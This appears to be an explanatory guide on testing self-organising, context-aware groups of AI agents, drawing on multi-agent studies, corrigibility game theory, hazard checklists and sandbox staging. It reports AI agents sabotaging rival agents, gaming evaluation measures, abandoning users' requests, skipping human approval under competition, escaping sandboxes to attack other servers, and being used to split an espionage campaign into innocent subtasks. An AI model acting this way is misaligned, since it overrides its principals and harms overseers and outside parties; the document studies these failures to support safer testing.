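# Testing self-organising and context-aware AI systems safely

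## What self-organising and context-aware AI systems are and why people build them

A self-organising AI system is a group of AI agents whose division of work arises from their interactions rather than being assigned from outside. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools, memory or both. It might read a file, run a program, look at the result and decide what to do next. Most of these agents run on language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Agents form a group once they can affect one another, even if they exchange no messages and only work on the same files.

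The usual alternative to self-organisation is a fixed pipeline. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a system in which developers set the agents' roles, order and communication rules before anything runs. MetaGPT, a well-known example, assigns its agents the roles of architect, coder and tester, as in a small software firm. Developers can diagram this structure in advance, and it stays the same over time. In a self-organising group, at least part of the structure is undecided at the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers then ask which structure emerges from the agents' interactions, rather than how well agents perform within a given one.

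The difference is one of degree, since designers may fix the order in which agents act but leave their roles open, or fix the roles but leave open which agents communicate with each other. A system that adjusts itself is not necessarily self-organising. In *Organic Computing in the Spotlight*, Tomforde, Sick and Müller-Schloer (2017) distinguish self-configuration, where a system changes its own parameters, from self-organisation, where it changes its structure (its components and the links among them).

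Emergent behaviour is a group-level pattern that nobody designed or instructed any single agent to produce. In *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with six language-model agents on a chat server, one agent became the hub that the others addressed most, another did most of the addressing, and a third stayed at the edge. Nobody could have found this pattern by studying one agent, because it consists of who replies to whom. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) points out that the same process that spreads work efficiently across a group can also make the group unstable.

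A context-aware system changes its behaviour according to what it detects about its situation, users, peers or history. Context awareness is separate from self-organisation, and a single agent can have it. But groups of language-model agents tend to have both, because whatever an agent reads during its work becomes part of the input it uses to produce its next action. A message from a peer can therefore change what an agent does without any special mechanism for adaptation.

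A software company might set 30 AI agents to maintain its code. They share a repository (the store that holds the code and its history) and a message board, and nobody assigns them work. Each agent repeatedly looks for a maintenance job, such as updating an outdated library or repairing a broken test, announces on the board that it is taking the job, and does it. Together they finish about 100 jobs an hour, or 2,400 a day, far more than the company's engineers could read through. After a week, a few agents do nearly all the database work, and another has become an informal reviewer whose approval the rest wait for. The agents also slow down when they see an approaching release mentioned on the board. This example is invented, but nothing in it is unusual. The specialising is self-organisation, the reviewer's standing is emergent, and the caution before a release is context-awareness.

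### From self-managing servers to groups of language-model agents

Self-organisation is a much older idea than language models. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) traces the term to the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who in 1947 applied it to a system that changes its own organisation rather than being changed from outside. Engineering work on the idea grew quickly in the early 2000s, when IBM warned that computer systems were outgrowing their administrators' ability to manage them. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) proposed systems that would configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves, given only high-level goals. They expected this self-management to come at least as much from interactions among components as from within each one, and compared it to the social intelligence of an ant colony. A parallel German effort, organic computing, grew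 out of a 2002 workshop and ran as a national research programme from 2005 to 2011. Its motto was to move design-time decisions into runtime. Its members also wanted people to be able to intervene when self-organisation had undesired effects, an approach called "controlled self-organisation", which Tomforde and colleagues admit sounds somewhat contradictory.

Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, defined a field concerned with coordinating large numbers of relatively simple robots, with social insects as the model. The robots sense and communicate only locally, and no central controller directs them. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) tested the approach outside the laboratory, on open water. The same control program worked about equally well with four robots and with eight. The researchers also removed robots in the middle of a monitoring task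 to see whether the rest could carry on. In *Roadmap for Animate Matter* (2024), Andreagiovanni Reina still counted no commercial applications of swarm robotics.

Language models removed one obstacle to building self-organising systems. Roboticists have to find local rules that add up to the desired group behaviour, which is hard. A developer using language-model agents can instead write the goal in plain English, open a message board and leave the rest to the agents, whose training already covers what a code reviewer or a project manager does. An agent can also switch specialisms without retraining, and an idle one costs almost nothing.

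### The case for letting agents divide the work

The oldest argument is that designers can't foresee the conditions a system will meet, so they should leave some decisions until those are known. In the maintenance example, nobody knows on Monday which library will have a security hole on Thursday, and a group that reassigns itself can respond without waiting for a new plan. Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues (2024) make a similar case on a national scale in *Artificial intelligence for collective intelligence*. They set out the strategy of a British research hub that wants decentralised agents to help with pandemics, city planning and financial stability, where information is scattered and keeps changing.

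The earlier engineers hoped to gain robustness. Tomforde and colleagues claim that self-organising systems return to acceptable performance faster than conventional ones after a disturbance, but call it a misconception that they generally perform better. Even this faster recovery needs evidence in each case, and *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) criticises researchers for often inferring robustness and scalability from the absence of central control without testing for either.

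Recent work on language models makes a bolder claim, that self-organising groups simply do better work. The largest experiment behind it is by Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, who reports more than 25,000 task runs (her tables account for 20,810) with 8 models, groups of 4 to 256 agents and 8 coordination protocols. A protocol here is a rule about who decides and who sees what. She gives detailed results for four of them:

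- Under central coordination, one agent reads the task and assigns roles to the others, who then work in parallel.
- Under the sequential protocol, agents act in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then picks its own role or sits the task out.
- Under the broadcast protocol, all agents announce the roles they intend to take, read each other's announcements and then decide.
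- Under full autonomy, all agents choose at the same moment, with only a record of roles from earlier tasks to go by.

The sequential protocol beat central coordination by 14% in groups of 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks with several dependent phases, and by about 12% with two other models. It beat full autonomy by 44% in a separate pilot with 8 agents running a much weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini. Central coordination also beat full autonomy in that pilot, by 0.640 to 0.503, so the experiment does not support the view that more freedom is always better.

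The scores need some unpacking. A separate language model acted as judge and gave each solution 1 to 4 points for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for practical use. Dochkina added up the four marks and divided by 16:

$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{accuracy}} + s_{\text{completeness}} + s_{\text{coherence}} + s_{\text{actionability}}}{16}$$

The lowest possible mark is 1, so $Q$ runs from 0.25 to 1, and percentage differences on a scale that doesn't start at zero are hard to interpret. In average marks out of 4, the 14% advantage is 3.5 against roughly 3.1, and the 44% advantage is 2.9 against 2.0. No human rated the solutions, and all the tasks were synthetic. Dochkina acknowledges that a model used as judge may favour wordy answers. This could matter here, because a chain of agents that each add to the others' work may well produce a longer document.

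Two differences could explain the sequential agents' advantage over the centrally coordinated ones: they chose their own roles, and they could read their predecessors' finished work. Dochkina mainly credits the finished work, which she thinks is more useful to an agent than intentions, old records or someone else's plan. A smaller comparison in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of roles. Eight agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when free to choose roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. With GLM-5, an open model, agents scored lower when free to choose, 0.519 against 0.574. Much of the 14% advantage may therefore come from what the agents could see, and rather little from their freedom to pick a role.

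Dochkina concludes from the GLM-5 result that self-organisation helps only strong models, but this may depend on the protocol. In *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents answer a question independently, estimate the value of each other's answers and then route messages from the better contributors to the rest. This protocol produced its notable gains with weak models.

Her groups did organise themselves, though it is unclear how much this helped. Eight agents invented 5,006 distinct role names across the tasks, but a new name need not mean a new kind of work. In groups of 256, about 45% of the agents did not take part. On simple tasks, 256 agents produced no better work than 64 and cost 4.6 times as much.

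### Bug hunts and a bad fantasy game

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two trials that are closer to the maintenance example. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent ruled on whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that each searched an assigned section of code and had no contact with the others.

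With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The group had a much larger budget of 27 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The group found about 10 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. The group could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had instructions to stay within each project's core directories. Roughly half of the group's findings were outside those directories. Excluding those findings lowers the group's rate to around 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable with the independent agents' rate.

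So the difference between 266 and 21 is weak evidence about whether coordination makes agents more efficient. Where the group looked is better evidence of self-organisation. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found in both searches. The agents in the group built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and searched wherever they expected to find the most. A human planner had decided in advance where the independent agents should search, and half of what the group found was outside that plan.

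Bug hunting suits a group because one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic's second trial used a task where one agent's mistakes could spoil the work of others. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser, using a shared forum and a shared repository. Some groups were told only in general terms to form teams, while others got a list of teams to form or a chief executive to take orders from. The instructions made little difference. Under all of them, the games were bad because they didn't run at human speed and their interfaces were very hard to understand.

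How the agents failed depended on the model. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the common code) and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because the agents kept out of each other's files and so collaborated little. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared a good deal of code and merged a high proportion of their pull requests. In an early version of the trial, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch (a private working copy of the code) the same name.

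Maintenance falls somewhere between these two trials. Many jobs in a repository are independent, like the bug hunts, so a group of agents that spreads out over them should do well. Others touch the same files, and at 100 jobs an hour two agents will eventually change the same function for different reasons.

### Do the agents listen to the one who knows?

The main evidence against the optimistic view concerns groups that have to agree on an answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put four models in a team with no assigned roles, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. They report that teams consistently did worse than their best member, by 6.3% to 41.1% on five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

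In those percentages, the "best member" is whichever agent did best on each question, so the comparison is with an imaginary chooser who always knows which agent to trust. Using the best single model for every question is a much less demanding comparison. Each figure in the table is the percentage of a test's 100 questions answered correctly.

| Test | Best single model | Team, left to itself | Team, told who the expert is | Always trusting the right member |
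|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Without help, the team roughly tied with the best single model on four tests, where differences of a point or two on 100 questions are too small to be meaningful, and did clearly worse on the mathematics test. The team beat the best single model on four of the five tests when the researchers told it which member had the most expertise on each question, but a deployed team would have nobody to tell it this. The table indicates that letting these models confer gained nothing over picking the best of them, and cost several times as much.

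The result is starker in exercises borrowed from research on human teams. In one, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one agent has the US Coast Guard's reasoning for every item. The teams' errors were 56% larger than that agent's own. Telling everyone who the expert was didn't help (the errors were 59% larger), whereas earlier studies found that human teams match their expert once they know who it is. The transcripts suggest that the teams did worse because agents without the expert's knowledge kept proposing a middle position. The more they did so, the further the team fell behind. Teams of eight did worse than teams of two or four. The same habit of compromise limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the ranking. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models that were old by 2026, so the size of the effect may not carry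 over to newer ones.

Pappu and colleagues advise practitioners to specify roles explicitly, and Dochkina advises them not to. They disagree less than it seems, because they made different comparisons. Dochkina compared ways of organising a group, on tasks that a group can split up. Pappu and colleagues compared a group with its best member, on questions that have one right answer. The maintenance agents face both situations. There is some support for self-organisation on problems like splitting up 100 jobs. But a group may well settle on a wrong compromise when it has to decide whether a risky library update should go ahead and only one of the 30 agents has seen the update break the payment system. On this evidence, the case for self-organisation rests more on flexibility than on better work, and that flexibility makes these systems awkward to test.

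### What ordinary testing takes for granted

Ordinary testing begins with a specification of what the program should do in each situation, and the tester checks that the program does it. In a self-organising group, the agents decide part of the specification themselves after the test is over. A tester can still specify that no maintenance agent may ever delete the backups, but has no plan against which to check how the agents divide the work.

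Testers also tend to start with the components, assuming that safe components with known connections make a safe system. This is reasonable for a pipeline, whose connections are fixed, but it fails when connections form during operation. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that behave well individually can still take part in harmful collective dynamics.

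Testing also assumes that the test conditions resemble those of use. In 2003, Kephart and Chess judged it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as real ones, and suggested trying out new components in the real system, alongside older, trusted ones. Context-awareness adds a difficulty that they did not discuss. A rehearsal with five agents, a copied repository and an empty message board differs from the company's real repository in ways that the agents can detect and respond to, and they may also detect that they are being tested.

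## Choosing what to test and writing down what counts as failure

A tester assessing the 30 maintenance agents might reasonably start with one. If all 30 run on the same model with the same instructions, any one seems as good a sample as another. Testing a single agent takes little work, and Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogue 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for doing so in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. But they warn that tests of single agents can't predict hazards that come from interaction, such as collusion or an error that passes from agent to agent.

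The benchmarks may not agree even on single agents. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four of them and found no evidence that the four ranked the models alike. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10. Four is a small sample, and these benchmarks cover different risks, so some disagreement is natural. Still, a company can't treat a good score on one of them as proof that the agent is safe, let alone the group. It has to decide what its own group must do and must never do, and test against that.

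### Harmless agents, harmful groups

Anthropic ran an experiment in which the agents' instructions were harmless individually but caused trouble in combination. Three copies of the same model had to translate a Python program on a shared machine, each into a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

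With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that killed rival processes in a loop, and planted code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle.

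It is hard to tell from how an episode ended how the agents behaved during it. In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out before eventually accepting a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then handed over the codebase, abandoning what their own users had asked for. Whether that outcome counts as a success depends on the criteria written down before the test.

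Anthropic built the conflict into this experiment and gave the agents enough control of the machine to lock each other out, so we can't infer from the results how often such fights would break out in ordinary use. The company does say that behaviour it had seen in real deployment inspired the test. Testing one agent with one instruction would have missed the problem, because there would have been no other agent to lock out.

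Groups can also fail at things their members do well. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Pappu and colleagues had found that teams of small, older models ignored their experts. The weakness seems to have persisted in much newer models, though less so in Mythos 5.

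*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined ethics as well as competence. The same model did 12 tasks, both as a single agent and as an "organisation" of agents with different roles and a common goal. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal and drew on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved programming. One was to write a policy for treating possible sepsis patients, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

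On average, organisations running Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goal better than the single agent did, but followed Anthropic's published standards of behaviour for its models less closely. The single agent scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Excluding refusals, which get perfect ethics scores, the gap was 2.27 points.

Shen and colleagues trace part of the gap to how the agents routed their messages. When some agents in a consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, although nobody had designed the system to do this. As a result, the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mainly from the willing ones. Agents working on a narrow piece of the problem also lost sight of ethical limits on the whole. Adding a review step was not enough to close the gap.

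A language model scored the consulting proposals for ethics, which is a weakness. But people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same gap, and their ratings correlated moderately with the model's (0.57). A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose tasks that set profit against ethics. Their claim, which they call narrow, is that there are realistic cases in which a model behaves acceptably alone and less acceptably in an organisation. This is enough to show that testers can't infer a group's conduct from a single agent's.

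People can also exploit the gap deliberately. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson cites a hacking group that had Claude break an espionage campaign into innocent-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents then carried out. An inspector who checked each subtask separately could have passed them all. He argues that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is another case where safety did not carry over from individual agents to the group.

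### Why agents that wait for permission may stop waiting

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when every agent in it is corrigible.

They start from a model of a single agent, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. The agent can act, wait for a human to approve the action or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. Acting is worth some amount $u$ that the agent doesn't know, and being off is worth 0. If the human always approves good actions and stops bad ones, waiting can't be worse than acting. Real people make mistakes, so the model has the human approve with probability

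$$\pi(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{e^{u/\beta}+1}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic human. The agent is corrigible if it expects at least as much from waiting as from either alternative:

$$E[\pi(u)\,u] \;\ge\; \max\{E[u],\,0\}$$

Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agent's beliefs about $u$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the agent is corrigible exactly when $|\mu| \le \sigma^2/2\beta$. With $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, it waits as long as it expects the action to be worth between −2 and 2. An agent waits because it is unsure of itself and has some faith in the human, and it stops waiting when it becomes confident enough.

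The calculation changes when a second agent is involved. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries have each put an AI agent in charge of responding to cyberattacks, and both agents detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other agent's payoffs mirror them.

| This agent's choice | Other agent acts | Other agent waits | Other agent is off |
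|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the other agent is off, waiting is worth 5 and acting 4, so each agent is corrigible on its own. When both are running, they do best if both wait. But if one acts, the other gets 3 by acting too and only 2 by waiting. The game therefore has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither agent gains by changing only its own choice): both wait and get 6 each, or both act and get 3 each. With these payoffs, an agent that expects the other to either act or wait should act if it thinks the chance of the other acting is above two-thirds.

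The payoffs are invented, and under the strict definition used, a group counts as incorrigible if a bad equilibrium exists, even if the agents never end up in it. The result therefore proves that the failure is possible but does not measure how often it happens. Testers can still look for it. For example, a maintenance agent that reliably asks before touching the payment system may stop asking when it expects another agent to push through a change first.

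### Thirty agents, one mistake

Agents can also fail together without communicating, because they are so alike. In Anthropic's game-building trial, 18 of the 30 agents named their branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group that had to build "something impressive", over half the agents chose one of two programming projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

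Identical decisions can cause harm when agents share a resource, though not when they are only choosing story titles. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

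Some arithmetic shows why this matters for testing. Suppose each maintenance agent has a 2% chance of making a serious error in a given run. If the 30 agents err independently, the chance of ten or more errors in the same run is

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\, 0.02^k\, 0.98^{30-k} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 2 in 10 billion. Now suppose that all the errors have one shared cause, such as a kind of library update that the underlying model always misreads, and that this cause turns up in 2% of runs. Each agent still errs 2% of the time, but when one errs, all 30 do. The table adds a case in between, in which a tenth of each agent's errors come from a shared cause and the rest are independent.

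| Cause of errors | Error rate of one agent | Average errors per run | Runs with no errors | Runs with ten or more errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 2% | 0.6 | 55% | 2 in 10 billion |
| One-tenth shared | 2% | 0.6 | 58% | 1 in 500 |
| All shared | 2% | 0.6 | 98% | 1 in 50 |

Single-agent tests can't distinguish these cases, even when averaged over many separate tests, because the error rate is 2% in every case. The group whose errors all share a cause even looks the best on an ordinary day, because 98% of its runs have no errors. Sharing only a tenth of the errors makes a mass failure about nine million times more likely.

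Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random from the three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents did, because their histories will differ. The maintenance agents probably vary less than most, because they share a model, a repository and a message board.

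A tester can detect shared causes of error only by giving every agent in the group the same difficult input at once and counting how many get it wrong. The result has to include this count as well as the average.

### Where testing the parts is enough

Some properties do carry over from individual agents to groups, and recognising them saves a lot of testing. Agrawal and colleagues find that corrigibility carries over if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because it starts to fail once the actions interfere with or reinforce each other. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as acting however the actions combine, but no company can assume its staff are error-free.

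A more practical method is to use contracts, which restrict how components can affect each other. A contract is a component's guarantee about its output, provided its input meets certain requirements. If each agent's output meets the next agent's requirements, an engineer can establish some properties of the whole chain from the contracts alone.

Reid and colleagues give the example of an assistant that passes a travel request to a booking agent. If the assistant sends the request as ordinary text, without a departure airport or class of travel, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the assistant has to fill in a form instead, those two fields stay empty, and the booking agent stops and asks.

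A form catches missing information but not wrong information. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, describes a hypothetical forecasting agent that misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand. Purchasing, production and logistics agents then all plan for ten times the real demand. A form would not catch this error, because 105,000 is as valid an entry as 10,500.

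Contracts are enough when the agents have no other way to affect each other, when the interface can check the property, and when the property concerns single actions or totals that add up in a known way. The rule that no maintenance agent may delete the backups can meet all three conditions. If no agent's account has permission to delete them, and no agent can obtain that permission, a group of 30 agents can't delete them either. Likewise, 30 agents with a hard limit of $10 each can't spend more than $300. The tester should check the permissions and limits, including any way around them, and can then take these items off the list for group testing.

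Most of what the company cares about doesn't fit this description. The agents can write anything in their shared files and on their message board, so they influence each other without a fixed interface, and two changes to the same function don't combine in any simple way.

### A checklist of hazards

The tester now needs some idea of what could go wrong in the rest. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute describes six ways groups of agents under one organisation's control fail. These are cascading errors, miscommunication, monoculture (the shared blind spots of similar models), conformity, a poor grasp of what other agents know or intend, and mixed motives. The institute's 2026 report adds others, including drift, in which the agents' shared understanding of a term or rule gradually moves away from what people meant by it.

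*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. This helps split up the broad heading of mixed motives. The table combines these lists and applies them to the running example.

| Hazard | What it could look like among the maintenance agents |
|---|---|
| Cascading error | One agent misreads a version number and nine others build on its update |
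| Miscommunication | One agent writes that the database is "stable", meaning that it has stopped crashing, and another takes this as permission to release |
| Monoculture | All 30 agents overlook the same flaw in a library |
| Conformity | The only agent that has seen an update break the payment system gives in to the other 29 |
| Poor grasp of peers | Two agents fix the same bug in incompatible ways |
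| Conflict | An agent with orders to cut costs keeps shutting down servers that another needs for its tests |
| Collusion | Two agents approve each other's changes without checking them |
| Drift | The agents come to use "reviewed" for anything that nobody has objected to |
| Unauthorised delegation | An agent with no access to customer data gets the data from one that has access |

Monoculture and conformity are easy to confuse because in both cases the agents agree on something false. Monoculture exists before the agents exchange messages, whereas conformity develops as they talk, so a tester can tell them apart by recording each agent's answer before and after discussion.

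A checklist like this doesn't rank the hazards, and the evidence for them varies a lot. Researchers have some measurements of cascading errors. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites a study by Barrak of agents that planned, carried out and criticised a piece of work. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they inherited. Many other entries rest on laboratory demonstrations or invented examples. The company should prioritise hazards that could do serious damage in its own repository, even where nobody has measured how common they are.

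### Writing requirements at three levels

A requirement turns a worry into something a tester can check. A usable requirement specifies an event or a quantity, a limit, usually a period of time, and the record where the tester can find the result. "The agents should coordinate well" is not a requirement, because two people could watch the same run and disagree about whether the agents met it.

A group of agents needs requirements at three levels. Agent requirements cover what any one agent does, whatever the others are doing. Interaction requirements cover what happens between agents, such as how they handle a dispute or a warning. Group requirements cover totals and patterns that no single agent controls. Testers used to ordinary software tend to write mostly agent requirements. With only those, testers in the conflicting-instructions experiment would have missed that three reasonable people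 had given orders that couldn't all succeed.

A self-organising system is supposed to rearrange itself, so if a requirement for the group specifies one arrangement, the system will fail the test for working as intended. Researchers at the University of Augsburg, among them Benedikt Eberhardinger, Hella Seebach and Wolfgang Reif, address this with a "corridor of correct behaviour". The tester describes the acceptable states of the system and leaves open how it moves among them. A disturbance may push the system out of the corridor, and it then has to reorganise itself to get back in. Their standard example is a production cell in which robots drill holes, insert screws and tighten them. If a robot's drill breaks, the cell leaves the corridor because no robot is drilling. It returns when the robots have redistributed the work so that every step again has a robot able to do it, and any distribution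 that achieves this is acceptable.

Write $C$ for the set of acceptable states and $s_t$ for the state of the group at time $t$. With a time limit $d$ for recovery, the requirement is

$$s_t \notin C \;\Rightarrow\; s_{t'} \in C \ \text{ for some } t' \text{ with } t < t' \le t+d$$

This suits functions that a group can lose for a while and then recover, but not harm that nobody can undo. If the agents publish customer data, it doesn't matter how quickly they take it down, so a requirement on such events should allow no time outside the corridor. The tester has to decide which kind each requirement is, and in effect this means deciding what the company is prepared to tolerate.

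Here are five requirements for the maintenance agents. The numbers are for illustration.

| Level | Requirement | A run fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1. No agent changes the payment system without an engineer's approval. | The log contains a single unapproved change |
| Interaction | 2. No agent blocks or undoes another's work in a dispute. The agents pass the dispute to an engineer. | An agent locks out a peer, kills its processes or reverts its change before an engineer has ruled |
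| Interaction | 3. If any agent reports that a change broke something, the change stays out of the common code until a test or an engineer has settled the matter. | A change enters the common code with an unanswered report against it |
| Group | 4. The agents' changes never break more than three of the company's services in the same hour. | A fourth service goes down within an hour because of the agents' changes |
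| Group | 5. Every open security hole has exactly one agent working on it. If this lapses, the group restores it within 15 minutes. | A hole has no agent, or more than one, for over 15 minutes |

Requirement 1 is about single agents, but the tester should also check it in the whole group. According to the work on corrigibility, an agent may wait for approval when alone but hurry when it has rivals. The tester should also check requirement 1 late in a long run, not only at the beginning. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the software around it usually replaces older parts with a summary. Li and colleagues point out that the summary can silently drop an instruction such as to ask before acting, and that real agents have then done destructive things.

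Requirement 2 comes from the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment. It applies to the entire run, so a run in which one agent locks out another, apologises and agrees to a truce still fails. Requirement 3 protects a lone agent that knows something by preventing the other 29 from outvoting its report. They don't have to believe the report, and the evidence suggests they often won't. False alarms will delay good changes under this rule, so the company may want to limit how many reports one agent can leave open.

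Requirement 4 covers shared mistakes, whether 30 agents misread the same update independently or one misread it and the others followed. The limit of three should reflect how many services the engineers on duty can restore in an hour. Requirement 5 sets bounds on the agents' behaviour but leaves open which agent takes a job and how the group decides, so the agents can specialise or swap jobs.

The tester should decide all this before the first run, because a broken rule is easier to excuse once the agents have completed 2,400 jobs, particularly if their messages contain a plausible explanation. The tester should also report each requirement separately, because in an average, many tidy library updates could offset an unapproved change to the payment system.

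### What about harms that nobody has thought of?

A list of failures may miss the most worrying behaviour of a self-organising group because nobody thought to include it. The Gradient Institute calls its 2026 list selective rather than exhaustive, and a longer list would still have gaps.

Part of the answer is to write requirements about effects rather than causes. The company can forbid four services from failing in the same hour without foreseeing why they might, so requirement 4 covers causes that appear on no checklist. This works only for damage that somebody is measuring. The company can extend it with little extra work by setting limits on everything it already monitors, such as network traffic to outside addresses, the number of new accounts or the cost of computing.

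Testers can also look for hazards by constructing detailed scenarios, as Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) do in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. In their power grid scenario, AI agents that trade electricity might follow one another and destabilise the market, keep prices up without explicit agreement, or develop their own ways of communicating. In a social welfare scenario, the interactions between agents amount to an implicit system of social scoring. This method shows that a harm is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Because it starts from the details of a particular setting, it can find hazards that a general checklist would miss. The company could ask a few engineers to build a similar scenario around the week before a major release.

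The tester also needs people to read what the agents write, without a particular requirement in mind. Probably no one would have predicted that agents with conflicting orders would organise a contest between programming languages, or that one of them would try to choose measures that favoured it. Anthropic's researchers could describe this because they could read the agents' reasoning. With 2,400 jobs a day, engineers can read only a sample, but they can include runs that passed every requirement. When they find something objectionable, they should add a requirement against it and test the group again.

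These measures don't fully answer the objection. Harms that build up slowly, or that fall on people outside the company, can occur without breaching any limit or being noticed by any reader. For instance, the agents might file so many bug reports with an open-source library that its volunteer maintainers give up on the project, and nothing in the company's logs would look wrong.

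## Containing the test, from simulation to limited pilot

The company now has five requirements and 30 agents that might break any of them, so it needs to run the agents together somewhere a failure does no damage. Testers usually choose a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain a test's effects. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped their sandboxes during a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's servers. Much of what a tester should check before starting comes from that failure.

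Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, each exposing the company to slightly more possible harm than the last. The group of AI agents runs first in a simulation, then in a sandbox with real tools, and then in a limited pilot.

### From made-up surroundings to real work

A simulation places the real agents in artificial surroundings. The maintenance agents run on the same model, with the same instructions and message board as in actual use, but a small program that returns plausible answers replaces the payment system. Reid and colleagues call simulation the workhorse of testing before deployment because the tester can vary one thing at a time. The tester can cut off the database, add a malfunctioning agent, or run 5 agents, then 15, then 30 to see whether the group's behaviour changes abruptly. Reid and colleagues also advise rewording the agents' instructions without changing the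 meaning, since group behaviour can depend on details that look trivial. For the same reason, a company that rewrites the instructions after testing is in effect deploying different agents from the ones it tested.

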